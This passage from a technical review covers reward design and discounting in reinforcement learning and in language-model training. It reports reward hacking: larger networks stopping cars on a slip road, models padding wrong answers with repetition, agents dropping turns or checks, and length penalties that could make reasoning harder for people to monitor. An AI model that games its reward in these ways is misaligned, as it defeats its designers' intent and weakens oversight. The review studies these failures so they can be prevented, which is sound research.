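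A reward of 1 for every step without hunger matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the correct policy maximised 25 of the 30 final rewards. When they were in opposite corners, it maximised only 14, so 53% of the participants had failed to encode the task.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to participants choosing rewards by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. 83% of participants did this, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

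By a rough calculation, the agent earns more by staying at the water than by going to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 2.7 on the way there, about 10 from eating until it gets thirsty, and −9 on the way back. It therefore earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and less if it gets thirsty on the way to the food. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps and averages 0.17 even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. Water is only a means to eating, so this reward function, written by hand in under an hour, creates the trap that Marklund and colleagues describe.

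Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them to one learning set-up at the expense of others. The count includes only people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. But the threshold for overfitting was low. A participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, with any of three algorithms. That is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, and chance may account for some of the cases.

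A computer experiment on the same task gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions at different discount factors and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function gave −1 in every condition except the best, which earned 0.1. Agents trained on it did well at γ = 0.8 and very badly at 0.99. A designer who tunes penalties at one discount factor therefore can't assume they will work at another.

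These results all come from one small game, and a research team would have more than an hour to write a reward function. But few real tasks have a reward with only four numbers, and a more complex reward may be harder to get right.

Two later studies suggest that experienced people also find it hard to judge a finished reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to pick the better of two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards and some ranked examples of behaviour, they were right 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking matched the examples, they were right 93% of the time.

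In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The five without the score changed their weights about 50 times each. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs, compared with 63% for the six who had the score. The standard error for the group without the score was 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four's almost never did. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

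### When agents become more capable

A designer who writes a reward by trial and error can test it only on the agents available at the time, and a stronger agent may find a policy that those agents missed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the intended reward.

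In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of the five, the drop was sudden. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true reward penalises long journeys and hard acceleration, while the flawed one rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks stopped their cars on the slip road instead. This raised the average speed because traffic on the main road flowed freely, but the stopped cars made no progress. A designer could not have predicted this from the smaller networks' results.

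Wrong weights did less harm than wrong measurements. Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but weighted them badly, and only one of those, with too small a penalty for changing lanes, led to worse results as networks grew. The other five measured something different or measured it in too few places, and four of them led to worse results. Guessing weights may still be risky, because the paper gives no numbers for its weights and it's unclear how wrong they were. In Riverraid, too small a penalty for jerky movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on that reward eventually lowered the true score.

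Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. The networks were also tiny by current standards, some with only a few dozen units.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later retested the traffic, pandemic and insulin rewards and found that each flawed reward was correlated with the true one under ordinary behaviour, yet training on it still led to reward hacking. A designer who checks a reward against everyday driving data could therefore find good agreement and still have a bad reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from similarly flawed rewards, which again led to policies far from optimal. They observe that most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that overvalue some behaviour. This describes the driving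 rewards that favour speed and barely penalise collisions, but not the two-level planner's reward, whose main fault is that it penalises standing still too heavily.

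## Do language models trained with time or length penalties show the same distortions?

A language model takes one step per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the robots and game players in the earlier examples take steps lasting seconds or fractions of a second. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model stops writing. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that works as an agent, for example by changing settings in a phone's apps, writes many tokens in each turn, so its designer can discount per turn instead of per token.

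Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, describe γ = 1 as common practice when training language models this way. The expected return is then the chance of a correct answer, so the reward does not favor short answers over long ones. Lower values discount the reward heavily because answers contain so many tokens. At γ = 0.99, the time constant is about 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Measured from the first token, the reward for a 1,000-token answer is discounted to 0.004% of its full value, or to 37% at γ = 0.999.

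Long answers are slow and expensive, so several research groups have tried to shorten them with discounting or other time penalties. Some of these models kept their accuracy, while others stopped too early or padded their wrong answers.

### Why discounting favours short answers

Suppose a model can answer a question in 200 tokens with a 90% chance of being right, or in 600 tokens with a 95% chance. Without discounting, the long answer is better. If the reward is discounted by a factor of γ per token, the short answer is worth 0.90 and the long one 0.95 · γ^400, relative to a reward at token 200. The long answer is then better only if γ is above 0.99986. At γ = 0.999 it is worth 0.64, so the model gives the short answer, which saves 400 tokens but is five percentage points less likely to be right.

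Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a γ close enough to 1 avoids this loss. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its correct answers take L steps on average, its return for γ near 1 is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks and p determines which policy is best. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a policy that stays optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest correct answers.

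How close to 1 is "sufficiently close" depends on the problem and on which policies the model can represent. If the long answer in the example were right 90.5% of the time instead of 95%, γ would have to exceed 0.999986. The smaller the benefit of extra thinking, the closer γ must be to 1 to preserve it, and a designer doesn't know the size of that benefit before training. The proof also assumes a finite set of policies. When γ is close enough to 1, discounting can remove only tokens that contribute nothing to accuracy.

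Ayoub and colleagues suggest that their theory extends to small penalties per token. Accuracy still comes first if the penalty is small enough, but unlike a discounted reward for success, a per-token penalty can make giving up better than trying. Suppose a hard problem takes 2,000 tokens and the model has a 10% chance of solving it for a reward of 1. If the reward is discounted and failure carries no penalty, trying is always better than giving up, which is worth 0. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token and no discounting, trying is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the model is better off stopping immediately.

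### Shorter answers at similar accuracy

To test discounting, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They trained four models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. For three of the models, the table shows the share of maths problems solved at the first attempt and the average response length.

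| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
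| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, produced outputs that were 14% to 22% shorter, with similar or better accuracy. The large gains on AMC and AIME are weaker evidence because those tests have only 40 and 30 problems.

These results show that a good γ exists for each model, but not that discounting is safe. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values and reported the one that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. When they varied γ for a smaller model on GSM8K, lower values reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy.

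Discounting the entire response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the grading program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. A model that changed too quickly could also learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To slow the change, the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

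An exponential penalty can also depend on the number of attempts. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model that answers a maths problem incorrectly sees a message such as "try again" and may answer again. A correct answer on attempt n receives a reward of 0.5^n. Liu and colleagues compared this with a reward that falls by 0.2 per attempt and with a constant reward. All three led to similar success rates, but the exponential reward reduced the average number of actions by roughly 10%.

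Liu and colleagues suggest that the model reflected more before answering. That is plausible, because a first-attempt success is worth twice as much as a second-attempt success. The reward also gives the model no incentive to stop after a mistake, since a late success still earns some reward and stopping earns none. But they trained the model on problems with checkable answers, where a wrong attempt does no damage, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong file on its first attempt may not be able to try again.

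### The shape of the decay

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, used a different curve for a model that reasons in rounds. At the end of each round the model writes a summary, and it starts the next round with only the question and that summary. With at most five rounds in training, a correct answer after n rounds earns

1 − ((n − 1)/5)²

and a wrong answer earns nothing. The table compares this with the two decaying rewards from Liu and colleagues, scaled so that success at the first opportunity is worth 1.

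| Attempt or round | Exponential (Liu) | Linear (Liu) | Quadratic (Yan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Under the quadratic curve, a second round of reasoning increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about 4%, say from 50% to 52.1%. A fifth round has to raise it by 78%. Under an exponential curve, every round requires the same proportional increase, and at γ = 0.5 each further round would have to double the chance of success. The quadratic curve therefore penalizes a little extra reasoning only lightly, but the penalty is heavy on problems that need a lot of it.

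The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters fit this. Compared with training on correctness alone, adding the quadratic reward nearly halved the average number of tokens across four tests, from 20,000 to 10,700, and lowered average accuracy from 54.0% to 50.6%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MATH500, the easiest test, and by 7 points on AIME 2024, a much harder one. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 and 3.2 points on the same two tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the size of the drops on it is uncertain. Yan and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for the average, but a user who mainly brings hard problems would lose more accuracy.

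### Low γ and abandoned lines of reasoning

A stronger discount can also change how a model reasons. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the per-token discount factors for the correctness reward and for a penalty on repeated text. The table shows the effect of changing the correctness discount factor, with the repetition discount factor fixed at 0.99.

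| γ for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Reinforcement learning with γ = 0.99 made the model worse on every test. The model also wrote "alternatively" more often and dropped approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because the time constant is only about 100 tokens and these models often reason for thousands.

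This may also help explain why Ayoub and colleagues had better results. They calculated one discounted reward for the finished answer, so a long correct answer earns less than a short one, but GRPO gives every token within an answer the same credit. Yeo and colleagues discounted from each token separately, which gives earlier steps less credit. Other differences, including the values of γ, could have contributed too.

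### Agents that take too few turns

The clearest evidence of harm comes from agents. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent completes tasks through a series of tool calls. One task might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the other alarms. A program then runs a set of checks on the final state of the apps.

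Ma and colleagues also run many of these checks after every turn. A turn earns half of the change in the fraction of checks passed, and completing the task earns 1. If the agent undoes its own progress, it loses the reward it earned for that progress. This works like potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps its progress reward when the run ends.

Agents trained with a discount of 0.95 per turn completed fewer tasks than agents trained without one. On 168 test tasks, the success rate fell from 71.5% to 68.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 78.7% to 65.1% for a 35-billion-parameter model. Each figure is an average of three training runs. Results varied a good deal between the discounted runs (the standard deviation was 7.4 points for the largest model), so the evidence that discounting hurts larger models more is weaker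 than the evidence that it hurts at all.

Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. If an agent inserts a turn that changes nothing in the apps, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the credit that earlier turns get for those rewards falls by 5%. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn wasted time or gave the agent a useful look at the data. When every run in a group succeeded, the shortest run had the highest average credit at least 92% of the time. Without discounting, the figure for the same runs was between 5% and 16%.

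The discount also distorts credit within a successful run. In a group of runs that all succeed in 30 turns, ignoring progress rewards, the last turn has a discounted return of 1 and the first has 0.95^29, or about 0.23. The average over all turns is 0.52. Because Ma and colleagues subtract this average, the first turn gets a credit of −0.30, so training discourages the early turns even though every run succeeded. Without the discount (γ = 1), every turn would get a credit of 0.

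They then sorted the tasks by difficulty, using the success rates of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

| Model size | Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
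| 9 billion | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes turns that medium and hard tasks need while hardly affecting easy tasks, but the claim about easy tasks holds only for the smaller model. With discounting, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points lower on easy tasks and succeeded half as often on hard ones.

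As a compromise, Ma and colleagues rewarded speed only on tasks the agent already did reliably, discounting only when every run in a group succeeded. The 4-billion-parameter model then did as well as it had without discounting. The 9-billion-parameter model still lost 4.5 points, a little under half of its loss under full discounting, and the largest model lost 4.3. Agents that learn to hurry on tasks they have mastered probably hurry on other tasks too.

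The results are hard to attribute to discounting alone, because the method splits each turn's credit into two parts, one for the whole run and one for the turn, and Ma and colleagues discounted only the second. The two parts then have different objectives, which could do some damage by itself. But Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with GiGPO, an existing method that uses a discount of 0.95 by default. Removing the discount raised its success rate by 5.5 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and by 17 points for the largest, and made almost no difference for the smallest.

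### Why wrong answers grow longer

So far, a wrong answer has earned 0, but many designers give it a negative reward. The earlier examples suggest that a discounting agent will postpone this penalty by writing more. Fatemi and colleagues show that a model may learn to write more even when γ is 1, because of how a common training algorithm divides the penalty across the response.

The algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to predict the reward as the model writes its answer. PPO makes tokens more likely when they lead to a better result than predicted, and less likely when they lead to a worse one. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back each prediction error spreads. A token k places before the end receives λ^k of the final error, which is another exponential decay. At the usual value of 0.95, a token 20 places back receives 36%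 of the final error, and one 90 places back receives about 1%.

The derivation has three steps.

1. Let R be the final surprise, which is the reward minus the prediction just before the end. Assume that the predictions change little along the way.
2. The tokens' shares of R add up to R · (1 + λ + λ² + …), which for a long answer is about R/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.95 this is 20R, however long the answer is.
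3. PPO averages over all T tokens and minimises the negative of the result, so its loss is about −R/(T(1 − λ)).

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 10/T, which is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. A longer wrong answer has a lower loss because the same total penalty is spread over more tokens. For a correct answer with R = 0.5, the loss is −10/T, which is lowest when the answer is short. At λ = 1, the loss no longer depends on length in this way, but errors in the predictions add up over the whole answer and make training less stable.

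The derivation doesn't prove that a model will write more, because it compares the losses of finished answers, whereas a training step changes the probabilities of individual tokens. But training can encourage longer answers more directly. The blame for a wrong answer falls most heavily on its last tokens, including the one that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. Fatemi and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO, showing that when an answer scores below the group's average, making the final token less likely reduces the loss.

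To test the theory, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Its answers grew longer as its loss fell. They present this as direct evidence that minimising the loss makes answers longer, but the evidence is weaker than that. The loss formula divides by length, so the loss would fall whatever made the answers grow.

With GRPO, the same model trained on the same kind of unsolvable problems showed the opposite distortion, and its answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group fails, none is better than the average, so the reward has no effect on training. That left only a penalty for departing from the original model, and the answers probably shrank because a short answer has less room to depart. This looks like the behavior of agents that end an episode early to escape a penalty at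 each step.

Fatemi and colleagues also found that models write less when they train on problems they can sometimes solve. After the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on eight such problems, its answers on four tests fell from an average of 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. All of that rise came from one multiple-choice science test, while accuracy on the three maths tests fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. So even without an explicit length penalty, shorter answers came with slightly lower accuracy in the subject the model had trained on.

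### A penalty that shrinks as the answer grows

Yeo and colleagues wanted a model to think for longer when it was unlikely to be right, so they made the penalty for a wrong answer shrink with length. A correct answer earned 2 if it was very short and 1 if very long, while a wrong answer lost 10 if very short and almost nothing if very long. An answer that ran into the length limit lost 10. These values followed a cosine curve instead of an exponential, but they raise the same problem as the crossing penalty that the robot waits out.

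With a limit of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer that uses half the limit gets a penalty of 5, but the same answer padded to 90% of the limit gets a penalty of 0.24. After enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, and it considered fewer alternative approaches.

Yeo and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 0.05 for every token in a repeated passage. A low discount factor, applied only to this penalty, gave the model precise feedback about where it went wrong. With γ = 0.99, the penalties counted against any token total at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, and most of that comes from repetition within the next hundred tokens or so. With correctness undiscounted, a γ of 0.999 for the repetition penalty gave the best results on three of the four tests. A single discount factor for the whole reward would have been too low for correctness or too high for repetition.

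Letting gains decay but keeping losses at full size is a simpler way to remove the incentive to pad. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. If both are multiplied by γ^n after n tokens, its expected reward is −0.4 · γ^n, which rises toward zero as the response gets longer. If only the gain decays, the expected reward is 0.3 · γ^n − 0.7, which falls with every token.

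The asymmetry has a side effect if the model is also allowed to decline to answer, for a reward of 0. When gains and losses shrink together, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. When only the gain shrinks, the model needs a chance above

1 / (1 + γ^n)

The confidence the model needs to justify answering starts at 50%, rises to 73% after one time constant, and reaches 91% when the gain from a correct answer has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. The model therefore becomes more cautious the longer it thinks. That may suit a medical question, where a wrong answer does as much harm after an hour as after a minute, but it also teaches the model to decline hard problems it has probably solved.

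### Do shorter answers leave out checks?

The most worrying possibility for safety is that a model under time pressure stops checking its work. If each turn multiplies the final reward by γ = 0.95, an agent that is about to finish gains from one more turn of checking only if the check raises its chance of success by more than 5.3% in relative terms. An agent that would succeed 90% of the time without the check would have to succeed more than 94.7% of the time with it. For that agent, a check that catches an error in one run out of 25 isn't worth making, even if the error would send money to the wrong person, because every failure gets the same reward of 0.

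The progress reward in *ProCredit* has a related gap. Ma and colleagues count only checks that fail at the start of a task, so that progress begins at zero. This excludes checks that the agent has left something alone, because they pass at the start. The agent must still pass these checks to earn the final reward, but in a run that fails for other reasons, damaging something it should have left alone does not lower its reward.

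The experiments provide little evidence about checking. Ma and colleagues count how many turns discounting removed but don't sort them by purpose, so the missing turns may have been checks, searches for information or parts of the task itself. Ayoub and colleagues measure accuracy and length, so a model that skips a check and still answers correctly scores the same as one that checks, or better if its reasoning is shorter.

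Counting words such as "recheck", "wait" and "alternatively" is a poor way to judge how carefully a model reasons, because they can accompany careful or hasty reasoning. Yeo and colleagues tracked these and similar words in a maths model during reinforcement learning without a length penalty. The model's accuracy rose substantially, but the words became no more common. Their other model wrote "alternatively" more often at low γ because it was giving up on ideas too soon.

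A length penalty could also make reasoning harder for people to monitor, because it rewards any way of saving tokens, including leaving out an explanation that a reader would need. Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reasoning, so their model could in principle have moved its working into the final answer, which isn't discounted. The total length of its responses fell, so it can't have moved a large amount of working there without also cutting some text. Accuracy and token counts can't establish whether the remaining reasoning still faithfully reflected how the model reached its answer.

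## What can repair or replace such penalties?

### A cap on expected harm

A designer who will accept one crash in a thousand trips can state that limit directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. The agent then maximises its reward subject to a cap on its expected cost. In place of a fixed penalty, the training program multiplies the cost by a number λ, which it adjusts after every batch of runs:

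λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − B))

C is the average cost per run, B is the budget, and η scales each change to λ. If a robot touches hazards 45 times per run, the budget is 25 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2 at each update. It falls once the count drops below 25. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls λ a learned price of breaking the limit.

A cap on contacts per run keeps its meaning when an engineer doubles the goal reward or lowers γ for the task, because the penalty weight λ adjusts. The engineer would have to retune a fixed penalty. But the cap limits only the average. A robot that drives cleanly in 975 runs and scrapes along a wall for all 1,000 steps of 25 others still averages 25 contacts per run. And if no policy can meet the cap, λ grows without limit and causes the same training problems as a huge fixed penalty.

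λ also reacts late. It adds up past overspending, so it tends to be too high by the time the robot meets its budget, and it comes down only after the robot has been overcautious for a while. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a cycle of violations and overly conservative policies. Its remedy is a quadratic penalty on the overspend, which acts at once. An older remedy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, adds one term for the current overspend and another for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances. It reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

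### Caps that no fixed penalty can reproduce

Even when training has found the right λ, using that value as an ordinary fixed penalty can fail. Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example. An agent starts in a safe state. It can stay there for a reward of 0 or move to a failure state for a reward of 1, after which the run ends. γ is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may not exceed 0.01.

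If the agent moves with probability θ, both its discounted reward and its discounted risk are 0.1·θ. The best policy within the cap therefore has θ = 0.1. Now replace the cap with a penalty p, which arrives one step after the reward. The return becomes

0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1·p)

If p is below 10, the bracket is positive and the agent does best to fail every time. If p is above 10, it does best never to fail. At exactly 10, every value of θ scores zero, so the agent may fail always, never or anything in between. No penalty singles out the 10% that the cap allows. (The example treats this as a single choice. If the agent chose again at every step, the right θ would be about 9%, and the critical penalty would still be 10.)

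An adjustable λ doesn't fully solve the problem. In this example, it would fluctuate around 10 while the agent switched between always failing and never failing. The average over training could meet the cap even though the designer wants neither policy.

When the cap on its failure rate is zero and the agent can avoid failure altogether, any penalty above the exponential bound derived earlier gives the same policy as the cap, so a designer can use either. A designer who will accept a small failure rate in return for speed needs the cap, and usually also needs an agent that chooses its actions partly at random.

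### Different time scales for reward and harm

A cap on discounted cost can also allow harm that happens late. Under the definition that Massiani and colleagues use, a failure that is certain to happen after n steps has a risk of γ^n. In the two-state example, an agent that waits one step and then always fails has a risk of 0.1² = 0.01, which meets the cap. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always crashes after 459 steps meets a cap of 1%, although a car that makes ten decisions a second would crash within 46 seconds under that policy.

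The designer can discount future harm less steeply than reward by giving harm its own discount factor. In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) train a second network to predict the discounted probability of failure, using a factor γ_safe separate from the task's γ. With γ_safe at 0.999, a certain failure 100 steps ahead counts as about 90%, even if the task's γ is 0.95.

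In the earlier choice between a short, risky route and a long, safe one, an agent that discounts everything with γ = 0.95 takes the safe route only if the crash penalty is above 3.0. If only the reward is discounted, this threshold drops to 2.3. If the mistake on the short route leads to a crash 100 steps later, the threshold rises to about 509 when harm is discounted too, but stays at 2.3 when it isn't.

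Discounting reward and harm at different rates can make an agent inconsistent, however. Suppose the crash penalty is 1, again with γ = 0.95 for reward and no discounting of harm. At 100 steps before the fork, the reward is discounted to almost nothing while the risk keeps its full weight, so the safe route is worth more (0.003) than the short one (−0.096). At the fork, the short route is worth 0.60 and the safe one 0.46, so the agent takes the short one. Hyperbolic discounting can cause the same kind of reversal.

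In a task that ends, removing all discounting from the objective removes the reversal. The safe route then scores higher whatever the size of the crash penalty, and the designer can add a small penalty per step to set how much each second matters. The learning algorithm can still use a γ below 1.

Honari and colleagues use their failure prediction to rescale the reward. They multiply positive rewards by 1 − λ·q and negative rewards by λ·q, where q is the predicted risk and λ is a weight. With λ = 1, a cost of 1 per step shrinks to 0.01 where the predicted risk is 1%, so an agent in a safe place has almost no reason to hurry. In seven simulated robot tasks, they report considerably fewer safety violations than six other methods, with higher or competitive returns. They compared whole methods, so the results don't show how much the second discount factor contributed.

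### Learning the worst moment instead of a sum

Summing danger penalties requires tuning a weight and can reward an agent for rushing past hazards. Reachability analysis, a group of methods from control theory, replaces the sum with a minimum. The agent has a safety margin in each state, which is positive when it is safe and negative when it has failed. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will have from that state on if it acts as safely as it can. If the value is positive, the agent can stay safe forever. Passing a hazard faster doesn't improve the value, and many distant hazards don't lower it as much as one near miss.

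Exact calculations require a grid over all possible states, which limits them to systems with about five variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent could learn the values from experience. The basic rule is

V(s) = min{ g(s), best V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state and the agent picks the action with the best value. This rule alone does not make learning converge, because an error in V(s′) can pass through the minimum at full size. So Fisac and colleagues mix in a discount:

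V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{ g(s), best V(s′) }

An error now shrinks by at least a factor of γ at each update, and the exact rule returns as γ approaches 1.

The discount hides late harm here too. Suppose a robot is sliding on ice towards a pit and can't stop. Its margin is 1 on the ice and −1 in the pit. With n steps to go, the value should be −1, but the rule gives V = 1 − 2γ^n, which is positive whenever γ^n is below one half. At γ = 0.9, the value turns negative only 6 steps before the fall, compared with 68 steps at 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. This is why researchers start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training.

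If the value measures only safety, a robot can also satisfy it by never moving. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) adds a target, and a run succeeds if the agent reaches it without failing first. The discounted version treats the run as if it might end at any step, and counts a run that ends before the target as a failure. At a low γ, it therefore identifies only states close to the target as ones from which the agent can succeed. This region grows as γ rises, but at no γ does it include a state from which the agent can't succeed.

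They tested this on a simulated particle that always drifts upwards and can steer left or right around obstacles. For comparison, they trained agents on an ordinary sum, with a reward of 1 in the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. The sum worked reasonably well with a penalty of 1, although the particle often passed close to obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned much more slowly. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, agents trained on the sum failed to steer around them from the central region. Some of the difference between the methods may come from the discount, because the sum had a γ of 0.95 and the new method had 0.9999.

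The guarantee holds for exact values, but neural networks only approximate them. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the network predicted success from a state where its own policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a game in which one car chases another. They recommend simulating the policy before trusting the prediction. When another agent proposes an action, the program simulates whether the safe policy could still succeed afterwards, and takes over if it could not. This eliminates false successes if the simulator is accurate.

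Work from 2026 tries to keep learning stable without distorting the values. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) object that some earlier methods achieved convergence by changing what the value means. Their rule preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and its results closely matched exact solutions in numerical tests. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) doesn't need a discount because it fixes a maximum duration, but it offers one as an option to encourage the agent to reach its goal sooner.

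Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that a single γ controls both stability and accuracy, so improving one harms the other. They instead look ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average before they cap it, and take the worst safety reading in that stretch. To keep learning stable, they add the network's own estimate of what follows only some of the time. One parameter sets the look-ahead and another sets the stability. On a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and avoid moving obstacles, they report more accurate predictions than with the rule of Fisac and colleagues. But they raised γ for that rule only from 0.9 to 0.99, and a higher final value would have been a harder test. Their method measures how dangerous an existing policy is but doesn't by itself produce a safer one.

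### Checking a reward before training

Many penalties have flaws that a designer could find with simple arithmetic. Knox suggests starting with the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, such as arrival, time taken and crashes. The designer combines them in a weighted sum and adjusts the weights until the scores rank runs, and gambles between runs, as people would. The designer puts hints about how to succeed in a separate shaping function.

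Consider a drone that has to cross a 100-metre yard at 1 metre per step, ten steps a second. At each step its designer gives it

progress in metres − 0.1 − e^(−d/σ)

with σ = 1 metre. A crash ends the run and has no penalty of its own. The direct route goes through a gap 10 metres long with half a metre of clearance, and a detour with plenty of room takes 130 steps.

| Run | Progress, time and danger | Score |
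|---|---|---|
| Through the gap at double speed | 100 − 9.5 − 3.0 | 87.5 |
| Detour | 100 − 13 − 0 | 87.0 |
| Through the gap at normal speed | 100 − 10 − 6.1 | 83.9 |
| Crash into a tree halfway | 50 − 5 − 1.6 | 43.4 |
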